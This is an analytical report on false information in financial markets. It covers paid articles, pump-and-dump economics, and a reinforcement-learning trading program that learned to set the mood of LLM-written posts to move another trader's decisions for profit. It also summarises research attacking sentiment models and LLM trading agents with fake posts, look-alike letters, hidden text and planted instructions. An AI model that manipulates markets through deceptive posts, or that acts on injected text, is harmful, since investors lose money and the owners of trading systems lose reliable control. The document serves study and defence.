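A few writers with a following can replace many bots. Seeking Alpha is a website where outside contributors publish articles about shares, often under pseudonyms. A public relations firm offered Rick Pearson, a regular contributor, money to promote certain companies without saying who was paying him. He instead went undercover, collected more than a hundred such articles by other writers, and took them to the SEC.

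One article in the scandal, published in September 2013, praised a drug-delivery technology at a company called Biozone. The SEC later alleged that Biozone's co-founder had paid for the article and knew that the company had abandoned the technology in mid-2012. Trading volume rose from about 1,100 shares on the day before publication to over 4.5 million two days later. A bot filter would not have caught the scheme, because the writers were real people who also published ordinary articles.

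In a newer method, fraudsters do most of the persuading in private. They advertise a fake investment club on social media, invite those who respond into a private chat group, and tell them when to buy a thinly traded share. The members' purchases push up the price, and the fraudsters sell to them. US complaints about this type of fraud rose 300% in 2025, according to *Social media sentiment and retail trading behaviour* (2026) by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. A pipeline that reads public posts would detect the advertisement at most, and then a price rise with no obvious cause.

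Some groups combine public and private channels. *The Rise of the Finfluencer* (2023), a law review article, reports that in December 2022 the SEC charged eight influencers with manipulating shares through Twitter and the chat service Discord.

### Why a post needs a trade

Somebody has to hold a position for a false post to make money. In a pump and dump, the manipulator buys shares, promotes them and sells while the price is high:

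profit = number of shares × (average selling price − average buying price) − costs

Suppose Halden's shares cost $2 and a campaign lifts them to $2.16. A manipulator who bought 50,000 shares beforehand would gain $8,000 if they all sold at that price. But selling so many pushes the price down, and if they sold for an average of $2.06, the gain would be $3,000. Someone with only $200 to invest could buy 100 shares and make at most $16 from the same campaign.

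The same calculation works in reverse for bad news. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less before returning them. In 2018, an author calling himself Rota Fortunae alleged on Seeking Alpha that Farmland Partners, which owns farmland, might have made up most of its earnings. The company's shares fell by about 40%. *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News* (Liu and Moss, 2022) reports that Rota Fortunae and his associates had sold the shares short before publication. The company needed three years in court to win its case against them.

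False tweets can move a share price yet earn their author very little, as they did for James Craig, a trader from Dunragit in Scotland. On 29 January 2013, he used a Twitter account that imitated the research firm Muddy Waters to claim that the US Department of Justice was investigating Audience, a maker of noise-suppression technology. He posted seven more false tweets over about three hours. The price fell 28%, from $12.35 to a low of $8.87. Craig bought $3,549 worth of shares before the exchange halted trading, and later sold them for a profit of $9, according to the legal blog SEC Actions.

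Craig moved the price a long way in the direction he expected. But even at the day's lowest price, his money could have bought at most 400 shares. Selling them all at $12.35 would have made him about $1,400. He tried again the next day, imitating another research firm, Citron, and making false claims about Sarepta Therapeutics.

People can earn money from false posts without trading. Promoters pay writers by the article, and some websites reward clicks. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets*, Austin Moss also mentions people who simply enjoy fooling investors. An author who uses a pseudonym risks little damage to their reputation by lying.

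The largest sums go to people who already own many shares. Galena Biopharma, a small drug company, paid for at least twelve promotional articles in 2013 and early 2014. Its share price climbed from about $2 to over $7, and the company raised $32.6 million during the rise by selling new shares. In January and February 2014, seven insiders sold more than $16 million of their own shares. The price dropped as news of their sales spread.

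### What paid articles did to prices

Galena might have been an unusual case. In *Fake News*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2019) gathered all the articles they could get from Pearson and the SEC's investigation, and ended up with 171 by 20 authors about 47 companies. They called an article fake if someone had secretly paid for it and the author intended to deceive, even if its forecast later came true. They compared these with 334 articles by the same people that they had no evidence were paid for or false.

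Over the three days after publication, trading volume rose about 50% more after a fake article than after an ordinary one. Prices rose only at the smallest companies, while at larger companies in the sample they began to fall straight away. The working paper gives two sets of figures for the smallest companies. According to its introduction, their prices rose 8% over six months, then lost the whole gain within a year and ended 2.5% down. According to a later section, they were up 13% after about 60 trading days and down 5% after a year. In both versions, anyone who bought because of the articles and held on for a year lost money.

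These numbers probably overstate the effect of a typical campaign, since the SEC is more likely to pursue campaigns that moved prices. The companies also tended to issue press releases and regulatory filings in the same week, so the articles can't account for the whole effect. A price rise that lasts for months seems unlikely to come from programs that trade in thousandths of a second. Trading increased most where small investors owned much of the company, which suggests that people were responding to the articles.

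Those readers showed no sign of suspicion. They used the words "fake" and "fraud" no more often in comments under the paid articles than under others, and they were less likely to call the paid articles wrong. When the scandal came out in early 2014, they became wary of everything on the site, and honest authors lost influence too. *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023), the published version of the study, reports that trading volume at small companies fell by 23.5%.

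*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, another study of Seeking Alpha, also found that fake articles attracted more attention and that commenters could not spot them. But it found no discernible rise in share prices, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Does Fake News Move the Stock Market* (2018). The two results may not conflict, because an effect limited to tiny companies could easily disappear in an average over companies of all sizes.

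To identify fake news beyond the SEC's cases, Kogan and colleagues used software that looks for language habits that psychologists associate with lying, such as avoiding the word "I". They set a strict threshold and tested the software on the articles they already knew to be real or fake. It labelled 18 as fake, 17 of them correctly, but missed the other 154 fakes.

Liu and Moss applied this method to Seeking Alpha articles from 2006 to 2018, and it could classify 125,475 of them. Articles it classified as fake peaked the day before a company announced its earnings and returned to their normal number within two days of the announcement. Genuine articles peaked the day after and stayed frequent for eight days. Liu and Moss argue that liars publish before an announcement because attention is building and readers don't yet have the company's figures to check claims against. Of the fake articles,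 57% discussed accounting, compared with 88% of the genuine ones.

However, the study concerns articles written in a certain style, and nobody checked their claims. An honest preview of next week's earnings may use more "could" and "would" than a review of published results. The timing still makes sense for a manipulator, who needs a time when readers care about a company but can't yet verify much.

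### A trading program that learned to post

So far, people have planned these campaigns. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) asked whether a program that could both trade and post would find the strategy by itself. His program used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually favours those that earned the highest rewards. To avoid committing fraud, Byrd ran everything offline, on a simulated exchange that replayed real orders for eight US companies and one index fund.

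About every 30 seconds, the program received data on its own holdings and a series of snapshots of other traders' standing orders. It then output two numbers. One set how many shares to buy or sell. The other, between -1 and +1, set the mood of a post written by Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta. At -1, for example, Llama had to write as an analyst who felt extremely negative about the share. The program's only reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio, and it was not told what either number meant.

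The posts went into a feed with many others that Llama had written from the real order data. A second trader, which could not learn, read a random sample of the feed about once a minute. A sentiment model labelled each post positive, neutral or negative and gave the label a confidence between 0 and 1. The second trader added up the confidence for each label and followed the label with the largest total. Three positive posts at 0.6 each would outweigh one negative post at 0.95.

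The learning program made an average of $533 per one-hour session when it could only trade, and $803 when it could also post. Posting raised its profit for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the program had learned to choose the mood of its posts so that the second trader would move the price in its favour.

The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't quite show it. The paper reports profits but not whether the posts turned positive when the program had shares to sell, which would be the most useful thing to know. Results also varied widely between sessions. For Tesla, the average profit with posting was $1,344, with a standard deviation of about $2,700.

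The second trader's average loss grew only from about $17 to $20, so most of the extra $270 must have come from the replayed orders. The traders who had placed those orders on a real exchange could not respond to the simulation, whereas in a real market they would have adjusted. The program also earned these profits on the same hour of data it had trained on. In an earlier test without the second trader, its average profit on fresh data was only about $20.

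Even with these limits, the set-up is worrying because it can produce false posts without a dishonest designer. The reward was ordinary profit, and the falsehoods came from a language model asked for lively posts. In one post, Llama accused unnamed others of a pump and dump and falsely claimed that traders had sold 10,000 shares within minutes.

### What the law punishes

The SEC filed fraud charges against Craig in November 2015, even though he had made only $9, over Twitter accounts that it said were made to look like those of well-known research firms (SEC, 2015). Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, forbids false statements about important facts in connection with buying or selling securities. The SEC has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, but not that the speaker gained anything. A federal grand jury also indicted Craig,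 and the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Scottish Citizen Indicted For Twitter-Based Stock Manipulation Scheme* put other investors' losses at over a million dollars. The civil case ended with a final judgment in May 2019, more than six years after the tweets (SEC, *Court Enters Final Judgment Against James Alan Craig*, 2019).

Under a separate US provision, anyone who publicises a security for money from the issuing company or a dealer must disclose the payment. Prosecutors can rely on this provision even if every sentence in a paid article is true. Galena and its former chief executive settled with the SEC in December 2016.

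Prosecutors relied on identity theft and fraud law rather than manipulation law in the case of the SEC's own hijacked account. Eric Council Jr., from Alabama, used a forged identity card to take over the phone number linked to the account, and accomplices then posted the false bitcoin announcement. He pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit aggravated identity theft and access device fraud. That May, a court in Washington sentenced him to 14 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $50,000. Identity theft is easier to prove than intent to move a price, and the charge doesn't depend on whether the thief ever traded.

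EU law goes further in one respect. The Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since July 2016, covers people who spread false or misleading information about a security if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. The French markets regulator used this standard to fine the news agency Bloomberg €5 million in 2019. In November 2016 Bloomberg had published headlines from a hoax press release about the construction company Vinci, whose shares fell by about 18% within minutes. Bloomberg had not written the hoax or traded on it, but the regulator held that it should have checked the release. An appeal court later reduced the fine.

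The regulation's definition of manipulation also includes taking a position in a security, commenting on it in the media and profiting from the effect on its price without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. Most pump-and-dump schemes fit this description, and influencers are an obvious target of this rule. ESMA warned them in January 2026 that they could be legally responsible for breaking disclosure rules.

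Neither legal system can punish a program like Byrd's, so courts would have to decide which person or company is responsible for what it does. If the owner told it to talk up a share, the case is ordinary fraud committed with a new tool. The case is harder if the owner asked only for profit and the program learned that posting helped. A 2011 US Supreme Court decision defines the "maker" of a statement as whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to publish it. That is most naturally the firm that runs the program, because the firm can withdraw the program's access to the account. The supplier of the language model fits the definition less well, because it did not choose the trade or when to post.

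A US regulator would still have to prove that the firm knew what was happening or was reckless. The firm could say it never imagined such behaviour, though that has become less convincing since Byrd published his experiment. The European test would be easier to meet, since a firm that gives one program a trading account, a social media account and a reward for profit should arguably expect the program to use the two accounts together. It is uncertain how courts would decide, because both sets of rules were written with human speakers in mind.

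Evidence might be easier to find than in a case where a person did the trading and posting. Byrd's program produced two numbers at once, one for its trade and one for the mood of its post. If a firm kept such records, an investigator could check whether the program praised shares while selling them, and whether anyone at the firm had looked at the records.

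## Altered posts and the models that score sentiment

Commercial sentiment feeds combine the scores of many posts, as the second trader in Byrd's simulation does, so an attacker can distort them by adding posts or by altering a post so that the software scores it wrongly. Anyone who knows the trading rule can calculate how many posts to add. Altering a post requires some knowledge of how the software scores text, but changing one word may be enough.

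### From words to a trade

The simplest scoring method is a dictionary. IHS Markit's *#Alpha* (2014) describes a Twitter feed whose dictionary gave sentiment levels for about 18,000 words and 400 two-word phrases. Many other systems learn from examples. At Bloomberg, people labelled news stories and tweets positive, negative or neutral, according to how a shareholder would feel on reading them. A model trained on those labels then gave each new text a score of +1, 0 or -1, and a confidence from 0 to 100.

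FinBERT, a widely used language model trained on financial text, also chooses among three labels. A program can turn the label probabilities into a finer score, for instance by subtracting the probability of "negative" from that of "positive". A post with probabilities of 0.85 positive, 0.10 neutral and 0.05 negative would score +0.80.

Bloomberg then averages the scores for each company, giving more weight to those with high confidence. During the day, it recalculates the Twitter average every minute from the last 30 minutes of tweets. It also publishes a daily average about ten minutes before the market opens. In one strategy that Bloomberg tested, a program ranks all companies by this daily average, buys the top third, sells the bottom third short and closes every position that afternoon.

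Other rules compare a company's sentiment with its own past. IHS Markit tested a rule that buys when a company's total sentiment is more than three standard deviations above its average for the past 20 days, and sells when it is more than three below. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *What Does "Everyone" Think?* (2021) describes a slower product, an index that is updated once a month to hold the 50 S&P 500 companies with the highest Twitter sentiment.

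### Outnumbering the genuine posts

Suppose that 200 genuine posts about Halden Toys have a mean score of +0.10, and that a program sells when the mean falls to -0.20. The genuine scores add up to +20. Each fake post scored -1 takes one away from this total and adds one to the number of posts. With n genuine posts, a genuine mean of μ, a threshold of τ and m fake posts, the program sells if:

(nμ − m) / (n + m) ≤ τ

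Multiplying both sides by n + m and collecting the terms gives:

m ≥ n(μ − τ) / (1 + τ)

For Halden this is 200 × 0.30 / 0.80 = 75. The total is then 20 − 75 = −55, or an average of −0.20 across 275 posts. Seventy-five ready-made accounts on X would cost less than a euro.

The calculation assumes that the model gives every fake post the lowest possible score. If the model gave them -0.8 instead, the denominator would fall from 0.80 to 0.60, and the attacker would need 100 posts. The calculation also assumes that the scores are combined as a mean, which extreme scores move more easily than a median.

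If the program weights posts and each fake one counts k times as much as the average genuine one, the attacker needs 75/k posts. Suppose the program weights posts by shares, and genuine posts about Halden have four shares on average. Five fake posts with 60 bought shares each would be enough. If it weights by followers and the average genuine author has 500, one post from a hijacked account with 37,500 followers would be enough. New accounts with five followers each would be nearly useless, because the attacker would need 7,500 of them. Weighting by followers therefore protects against cheap bots but increases the danger from a hijacked account.

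Weighting by confidence has a milder effect. If the genuine posts had a confidence of 60 and some blunt fakes had 95, the attacker would need 48 posts.

Two hundred posts a day is also a lot for most companies. After filtering, IHS Markit's feed averaged only 6.4 tweets a day per company, though Apple often had more than 1,000. If a company had six genuine posts a day and the same mean and threshold as Halden, an attacker would need only three fake ones. IHS Markit found that some of the highest and lowest scores were based on one or two tweets, so it repeated its test without companies that had fewer than three, a minimum that an attacker could easily meet with fake tweets.

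A rule based on a company's own history is just as sensitive when few people post about the company. If Halden's daily total is usually about 2, with a standard deviation of 1.5, five extra posts scored +1 would push it more than three standard deviations above normal. The attacker couldn't repeat this every day, though, because the fake posts would soon raise the 20-day average.

Real feeds filter more than the ones in these examples. According to Social Market Analytics' *SMA S-Score Methodology*, which describes a later version of the same feed for customers of the broker Fidelity, the company rates accounts over time and counts only those it considers relevant. Seventy-five new accounts might therefore have no effect. An attacker would have to build up a record for each account or take over accounts that already had one.

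*Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) instead merges related news coverage into summaries before scoring, so that repeating a story doesn't give it more influence. This would stop 75 versions of one rumour from triggering the sale. But if Halden's 200 posts were merged into eight separate stories with the same mean score, three different false stories would be enough to trigger it.

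### Changing the words

A sentiment model may misjudge even a true and clearly written sentence. Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, took 317 sentences about company results and replaced a key term in each with its opposite, such as "profit" with "loss". FinBERT gave 288 of the altered sentences (90.85%) the same label as the originals. For example, when they changed a headline from falling earnings to falling losses, the label stayed negative, although smaller losses are good news.

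They counted every unchanged label as an error but do not report having people label the altered sentences, so a few of those labels may have been right. The pattern still suggests that FinBERT relies more on verbs such as "dropped" and the numbers beside them than on what rose or fell. An attacker could exploit this with true posts, which fact-checking would not catch. For example, a post about a company's shrinking losses might lower its sentiment score.

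*Sentiment Spin* (2023) used GPT-3, an early large language model, to reword negative sentences while keeping their meaning, so that dictionary methods misjudged them. The success rate was close to 99%. Dictionary methods are easy to fool because the writer only has to avoid the words in the dictionary, and a company announcing bad results has an obvious reason to do so.

Trained models are harder to fool this way. *Battle of Transformers* (Leippold and Can Turetken, 2024) used GPT-4o to paraphrase financial sentences. *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means* (tommijohnsen) reports that the paraphrases cut FinBERT's accuracy on sentences from its training data from 97.2% to 71.0%. The accuracy of FinGPT, another finance model, fell from 99.2% to 78.5%.

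### A changed word in a quoted tweet

A wrong label matters to a trader only if it changes a trade. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of this on three academic models, Stocknet, FinGRU and FinLSTM. Each uses tweets and past prices to predict whether a share will rise or fall the next day. The data covered 88 companies from 2014 to 2016.

Twitter users can't edit other people's tweets, but they can quote them, so the simulated attacker added an altered copy of a real tweet and left the original in place. In the main test, the attacker could replace one word in one tweet, and only on the day of the prediction. The new word had to come from a list of words that software rated as similar to the old one. The researchers chose the tweet and the word using the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in its input.

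The attack success rate was between 11.8% and 19.7%, depending on the model and the search method. Random substitutions reversed 4.5% to 11.9% of predictions, so a large part of the effect came from the models' general instability. Altering more words or tweets helped only slightly. Replacing the original tweet, which an ordinary user can't do, worked much better than adding a copy.

Xie and colleagues also simulated a $10,000 portfolio that bought the shares Stocknet expected to rise and sold them a day later. After about two years it was worth 75% of its starting value without the attack and 43% with it, an extra loss of $3,200. (IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* gives the final values as $7,000 and $3,800, with the same difference.) The portfolio lost a quarter of its value even without the attack, so Stocknet is a poor stand-in for a model that a firm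 would use.

The attack was also less practical than the publicity suggested. The experiment used the inner workings of the models it attacked, and the paper leaves black-box attacks for future work, although IBM Research quotes Dakuo Wang, one of the researchers, as saying that a manipulator needs no access to an investor's model. The researchers attacked only predictions that turned out to be correct, which a real attacker couldn't identify until the next day's prices were known. If they did the same in the portfolio simulation, it overstates the loss.

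Some of the substitutes were not synonyms, such as "unsettled" for "buy" and "playday" for "moment". A person would probably notice either change, and a model that gave a less positive output without the word "buy" was arguably processing the post correctly.

It isn't obvious who would gain from such an attack. Yong Xie points out in Laws (2022), *Research shows modified retweets could fool stock trader algorithms*, that attackers can't see the results. Wang suggests that a trading firm might switch off its own model for ten to thirty minutes, mislead its competitors' models and profit from their mistakes. The firm would still have to guess which way those models would err.

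### Losing a headline or reversing it

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) measured how much a single day of altered headlines would cost a complete trading system. Their system traded ten large US companies with an imaginary $1 million from February 2024 to April 2025. One model forecast each share's next price from the previous 50 days of trading. FinBERT scored headlines from the news supplier Refinitiv for sentiment, and the program averaged each company's scores by day and then over seven days. It then calculated a weighted sum of the price forecast and the news average, and traded at the next morning's opening if the sum passed a threshold. The system earned 19.22% over the 14 months, compared with 7.9% when it used price forecasts alone.

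The attacker in this study might be a dishonest editor or someone who has broken into a publisher's system. They can alter headlines about one company on one day but have no access to the trading system. Rizvani and colleagues tested two manipulations that a human reader wouldn't see. One replaces letters in the company's name with Cyrillic letters that look the same but have different computer codes. The other adds a phrase about losses and layoffs, formatted so that a web browser doesn't display it. The hidden phrase contains no instructions, so this is still input poisoning. The researchers ran about 8,000 simulations, one for each combination of company, day and manipulation.

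The look-alike letters stopped 5,957 of 6,012 headlines (99.1%) from being matched to the right share. The headlines' sentiment scores hardly changed, but they no longer counted towards any company's average. In effect, the attacker removes a piece of news, good or bad, from the program's decision.

A headline containing the hidden phrase is still matched to the right company but gets the wrong score. The phrase switched 65.6% of headlines between positive and negative. For nine headlines about Nvidia from 1 August 2024, the mean score fell from +0.50 to -0.89. Because the program averages scores over seven days, that one day would lower Nvidia's news signal by about 0.20 for a week. Using both manipulations on the same headline would be pointless, since the false score would never be assigned to the company.

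Look-alike letters reduced the system's return by 3.67 percentage points on average, and hidden text by 3.18. With either method, the most damaging attack was on Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024. It reduced the return by 17.7 points, which wiped out nearly all the profit. Look-alike letters in Nvidia headlines a day later would have raised the return by 4.58 points. Rizvani and colleagues call these annual returns in their abstract, but in their results they give the cumulative return over 14 months.

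The average loss is surprisingly large. Headlines about ten companies added 11.3 points to the return over 14 months, yet losing one company's headlines for one day lowered the return by about a third of that. Chance probably played a large part. One changed decision leaves the program with different shares and cash, which alters its later trades. The look-alike letters also changed at least one decision in every trial, so the system seems to have been very sensitive to small changes in its signal.

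Rizvani and colleagues then replaced FinBERT with nine other models. The table shows the average size of the change in return, in percentage points, regardless of whether the return rose or fell, which is why FinBERT's figure for look-alike letters is above 3.67.

| Model | Headlines linked correctly: normal / look-alike letters | Scores reversed by hidden text | Average change in return: look-alike letters / hidden text |
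|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 90.0% / 0.9% | 65.6% | 4.5 / 3.2 |
| FinLLaMA | 90.9% / 11.2% | 85.0% | 3.9 / 4.0 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.3% / 12.1% | 86.0% | 3.8 / 3.9 |
| FinGPT | 93.2% / 12.8% | 84.0% | 4.0 / 4.1 |
| 4o-mini | 89.4% / 14.1% | 46.0% | 3.5 / 3.6 |
| 4o-mini-high | 94.4% / 35.7% | 80.7% | 2.6 / 2.8 |
| 4o | 94.9% / 36.0% | 45.0% | 2.6 / 2.7 |
| o3 Pro | 95.0% / 46.4% | 86.4% | 2.2 / 2.4 |
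| GPT-5 | 94.5% / 50.0% | 43.0% | 2.0 / 2.1 |
| o3 | 96.7% / 88.4% | 40.0% | 0.5 / 0.7 |

OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, often recognised the Cyrillic letters and read the name correctly. It earned less than FinBERT on unaltered headlines, 16.8% against 19.2%, but one average attack with look-alike letters would more than cancel FinBERT's lead. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results provide little evidence about the newest ones.

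Hidden text reversed far more of o3 Pro's scores than 4o-mini's but changed o3 Pro's returns less, which is hard to explain. The paper also says FinBERT matched headlines to companies, but FinBERT produces only sentiment labels, so other software presumably did the matching.

### Would altered text reach a real system?

Rizvani and colleagues checked four popular programs for scraping web pages. Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio kept hidden text, while newspaper3k removed some of it. None converted look-alike letters to ordinary ones. Three trading platforms, Backtrader, QuantConnect and OpenBB, did little or no cleaning, and in September 2025 the researchers warned the people who maintain them. These results are for the default settings, and a firm can add its own text cleaning.

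The researchers also sent a questionnaire to 83 people in financial technology and received 27 replies, mostly from asset managers and hedge funds. About 70% said that using AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading was at least somewhat common in their industry. Fifteen thought it somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause an AI system to make a wrong trade, and nine thought it very realistic. The researchers had found the recipients online, so the sample may not be typical. The question was also broad enough to cover an ordinary false report. Sixteen said that data providers prepare their news, so a weakness in scraping software may not affect them directly. The study could not establish whether these providers clean the text.

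Neither manipulation is much use to someone who can only post on social media. Look-alike letters in the attacker's own post would only stop the program from counting it. To remove somebody else's good news, the attacker has to alter that person's text. A company, however, might use look-alike letters in its own announcement to keep bad news from trading programs. Hidden text requires control over a web page's formatting, which X doesn't give its users. Posting more or choosing the visible words carefully is more practical for an ordinary account holder.

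### What backtests leave out

The losses in these studies come from backtests, which replay a trading strategy on past prices. Those prices don't change when the program trades, but in a real market a large sale pushes the price down. If fake posts made a program sell 50,000 Halden shares at $2, a backtest would record proceeds of $100,000, while a real sale at an average of $1.94 would bring the owner $97,000. The fall in price might then lead a model that forecasts from past prices to sell more, and other firms' programs might follow.

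Rizvani and colleagues deducted a commission and a fixed allowance for slightly worse prices. These deductions are reasonable for a single $1 million account trading shares in some of the world's largest companies, because its orders would hardly affect share prices. They would be too low if many firms read the same altered headline and sold together, or if the company were small.

Small companies are also where sentiment trading has looked most profitable. Bloomberg's strategy of buying the top third and selling the bottom third returned 26% a year on small US companies between January 2015 and August 2016. Its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility, was 4.25, which is extremely high. On the S&P 500 the same strategy returned about 3.4%. These figures assume no trading costs, which Bloomberg concedes could wipe out the profit from small companies. If they did, few firms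 would use the strategy, and an attack on it would do less harm than the backtest implies.

Backtests can also overstate how well a language model trades, because a model tested on 2024 may have been trained on text from 2025 that shows which companies did well. Ren and colleagues cite *Profit Mirage*, a study in which the Sharpe ratios of language-model trading agents fell by 51% to 62% in tests on periods after their training data ended. The version of FinBERT that Rizvani and colleagues used dates from 2020, so it had no such advantage. GPT-5 may have had one, which would make its normal profit, and perhaps its loss under attack, unreliable.

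Fixed prices also make it impossible to measure what the attacker would earn. The simulated victim loses money, but its trades never move the price in the attacker's favour, so neither Xie and colleagues nor Rizvani and colleagues show that an attack would be profitable.

In a backtest, researchers can run the same 14 months with and without the altered headlines. A real firm that earned 15.5% could not make that comparison, so it would not know that it would have earned 19.2% from the unaltered headlines. Rizvani and colleagues argue that its managers would therefore probably never suspect an attack.

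## False reports read by language-model trading agents

A language-model agent decides whether to trade, whereas a sentiment model only scores text. One false report may therefore be enough to cause a trade if the agent treats it as a reason to act. Several research groups tested this in 2025 and 2026, using past market data rather than trading real money.

### Instructions and evidence

Prompt injection often fails against a trading agent because it asks the agent to break its owner's rules, and the model usually follows the owner. Wang and Saxena gave their agent a trend-following strategy, limited it to one position at a time and supplied the day's news as evidence. A planted line that orders the agent to drop this strategy conflicts with those rules, but the agent can act on a false report of the chief executive's arrest and still follow them.

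The main experiment tested each of 25 pieces of false information and 20 planted instructions on 15 US stocks, with ten runs per combination. An attack counted as successful if the agent chose a different action or number of shares than it had without the planted text. In 150 runs with nothing planted, the agent never changed its decision, so random variation can't explain the results. Including follow-up tests, the study covers about 10,000 decisions.

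| Planted text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One concrete false event | 79.1% |
| An invented panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A few selected indicators | 52.5% |
| A vague claim that sentiment has changed | 50.7% |
| **All false information** | **61.7%** |
| Instructions that claim authority over the agent | 22.8% |
| Instructions that replace its rules | 16.9% |
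| Instructions to ignore its trading limits | 8.9% |
| Instructions to misuse its tools | 6.7% |
| **All instructions** | **13.8%** |

The gap is large, but the two groups overlap, because the texts with selected indicators also instructed the agent to decide on those indicators alone. Some of the other group's instructions were about tools, which the agent didn't have, so they could not work as intended. Without them, the success rate is 16.2%. All the instructions in that group were also generic. Wang and Saxena cite earlier work in which similar texts succeeded at least 90% of the time against general-purpose models. An attacker who wrote instructions specifically for a trading agent might do better than 14%.

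The result may also depend on the agent's job. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a team of agents in which analysts read the news and social media and write reports for other agents to act on. When a tenth of the news articles were false, the team made the trade the attacker wanted on about 20% of the days when it would otherwise have done something else. With instructions added to a tenth of the Reddit posts, the figure was 24% to 30%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the results provide no evidence that false reports work better than instructions. An analyst that only summarises posts has no trading rule for an instruction to contradict.

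The 10,000 decisions also provide less independent information than 10,000 separate tests would. The main experiment used market data from a single trading day, so it covers 15 market situations, each paired with the same texts. Wang and Saxena set the model to vary its answers very little, so the ten repetitions mostly gave the same answer. For three stocks, false information had a success rate of exactly 40.0%, as would happen if ten of the 25 texts always worked and the other fifteen never did.

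### What made a report succeed

Two false reports of about 30 words each changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks in every repetition. One announced the chief executive's arrest, and the other the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue. Wang and Saxena then varied the wording. When they removed either the source or the words that marked the news as urgent, the arrest report's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. Presenting the news as unconfirmed reduced success by 60% to 80%. They conclude that the agent responds to outward signs of credibility, which are easy to add to a false report.

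This part of the study was small, with each of five reports tested on one stock and five repetitions per wording. The outcome is also all or nothing, so if a decision was already close to changing, a cue with a modest effect on the model could move the success rate from 100% to 0%. The result shows that wording can decide a trade, but not how much a source usually affects the decision.

By contrast, Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found that the average effect of false articles was almost the same whether they were labelled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website. They attacked forecasting programs that search 17.4 million news articles, summarise the relevant ones and estimate the probability of an event. Of the forecasts that could have been moved across the 50% line, one false article per question moved 56%, and five moved 69% to 73%. Five neutral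 articles moved 17% to 32%, so some of these changes would have happened anyway. When asked whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would be insolvent in 2025, one program raised its estimate from 15% to 95% after five false articles.

Wang and Saxena suggest that a trading agent gives weight to sources while a forecaster ignores them, but their study and Lu and Zhang's changed different things. Wang and Saxena removed the source from the report's own wording. Lu and Zhang changed only the publisher's name attached to an article of 350 to 500 words, which may have quoted many other sources. Their programs also summarised the articles before forecasting, and could have dropped the publisher's name then.

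The forecasting programs used small models (7 to 8 billion parameters), and even without an attack they scored worse than someone who answered every question with 15%, the share of events that happened. Their filter rated each article's relevance, and it gave the false articles an average of 5.8 out of 6 and the genuine ones 3.4, because the attacker had written the false ones to fit the question. A stricter filter therefore removed more genuine articles than false ones and made the attack stronger.

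### The agent's next trade

The effect of the same false text can depend on what the agent was about to do. In Wang and Saxena's main experiment, an invented indicator panel changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have done nothing, but only 12% when it was about to buy. In the second case, the agent's real indicators already supported the purchase. Reports of false events changed 69% and 100% of decisions in the two situations, respectively.

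Once the agent owned the stock, the measured success rate of false reports was 0%, but this doesn't mean the agent was safe. It was going to sell in those tests anyway, so a false report that made it sell would not count as a change.

Good news usually succeeded more often than bad news. In a separate test with 22 invented events, reports of better-than-expected earnings succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 22% for reports of worse-than-expected earnings. An agent with no shares can respond to good news by buying, while bad news often confirms its decision not to buy. When a report changed the trade, the new trade matched the report's intended direction in 87% of cases. In most of the other cases, the agent cancelled a purchase after bad news but did not sell.

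Success also depended on the owner's instructions. Across five stocks, it averaged 70% when the owner told the agent to trade aggressively and 28% when the owner told it to be conservative. Reports that named the wrong company changed only 7% of the agent's decisions.

Wang and Saxena surrounded one false report with up to 240 other headlines, and it still changed every decision in tests on three stocks. In the Halden example, by contrast, one extra post scored -1 among 200 genuine ones would lower the average only from +0.10 to about +0.095. An agent doesn't have to average what it reads, and a person would also give an arrest more weight than general market commentary. The other headlines were 12 invented items about the wider economy, repeated up to 20 times. None were about the company, so the test does not show what would happen if genuine reports contradicted the false one.

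### Labels and larger models

In most of these tests, Wang and Saxena placed the false text at the end of the news under a marker identifying it as adversarial. No real attacker would add such a marker, and it might lead a cautious model to discount the text. They therefore retested their 12 strongest event reports on three stocks, presenting each as an ordinary headline at the top of the news.

| Model | Labelled, at the end | Unlabelled, at the top |
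|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

With the label, Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune to the false reports. The test changed the label and the position at the same time, so either could explain the difference. It also used the reports that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so these rates are a poor guide to how well an average false report would work.

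Wang and Saxena tested mostly small, cheap models because news loses its trading value quickly and a private investor won't pay much for each decision. They also tried two larger OpenAI models on five labelled attacks and five stocks. The attacks' average success rate was 65% for GPT-4o-mini, 44% for GPT-4o and 45% for GPT-5, and they conclude that GPT-5 is no better protected than GPT-4o.

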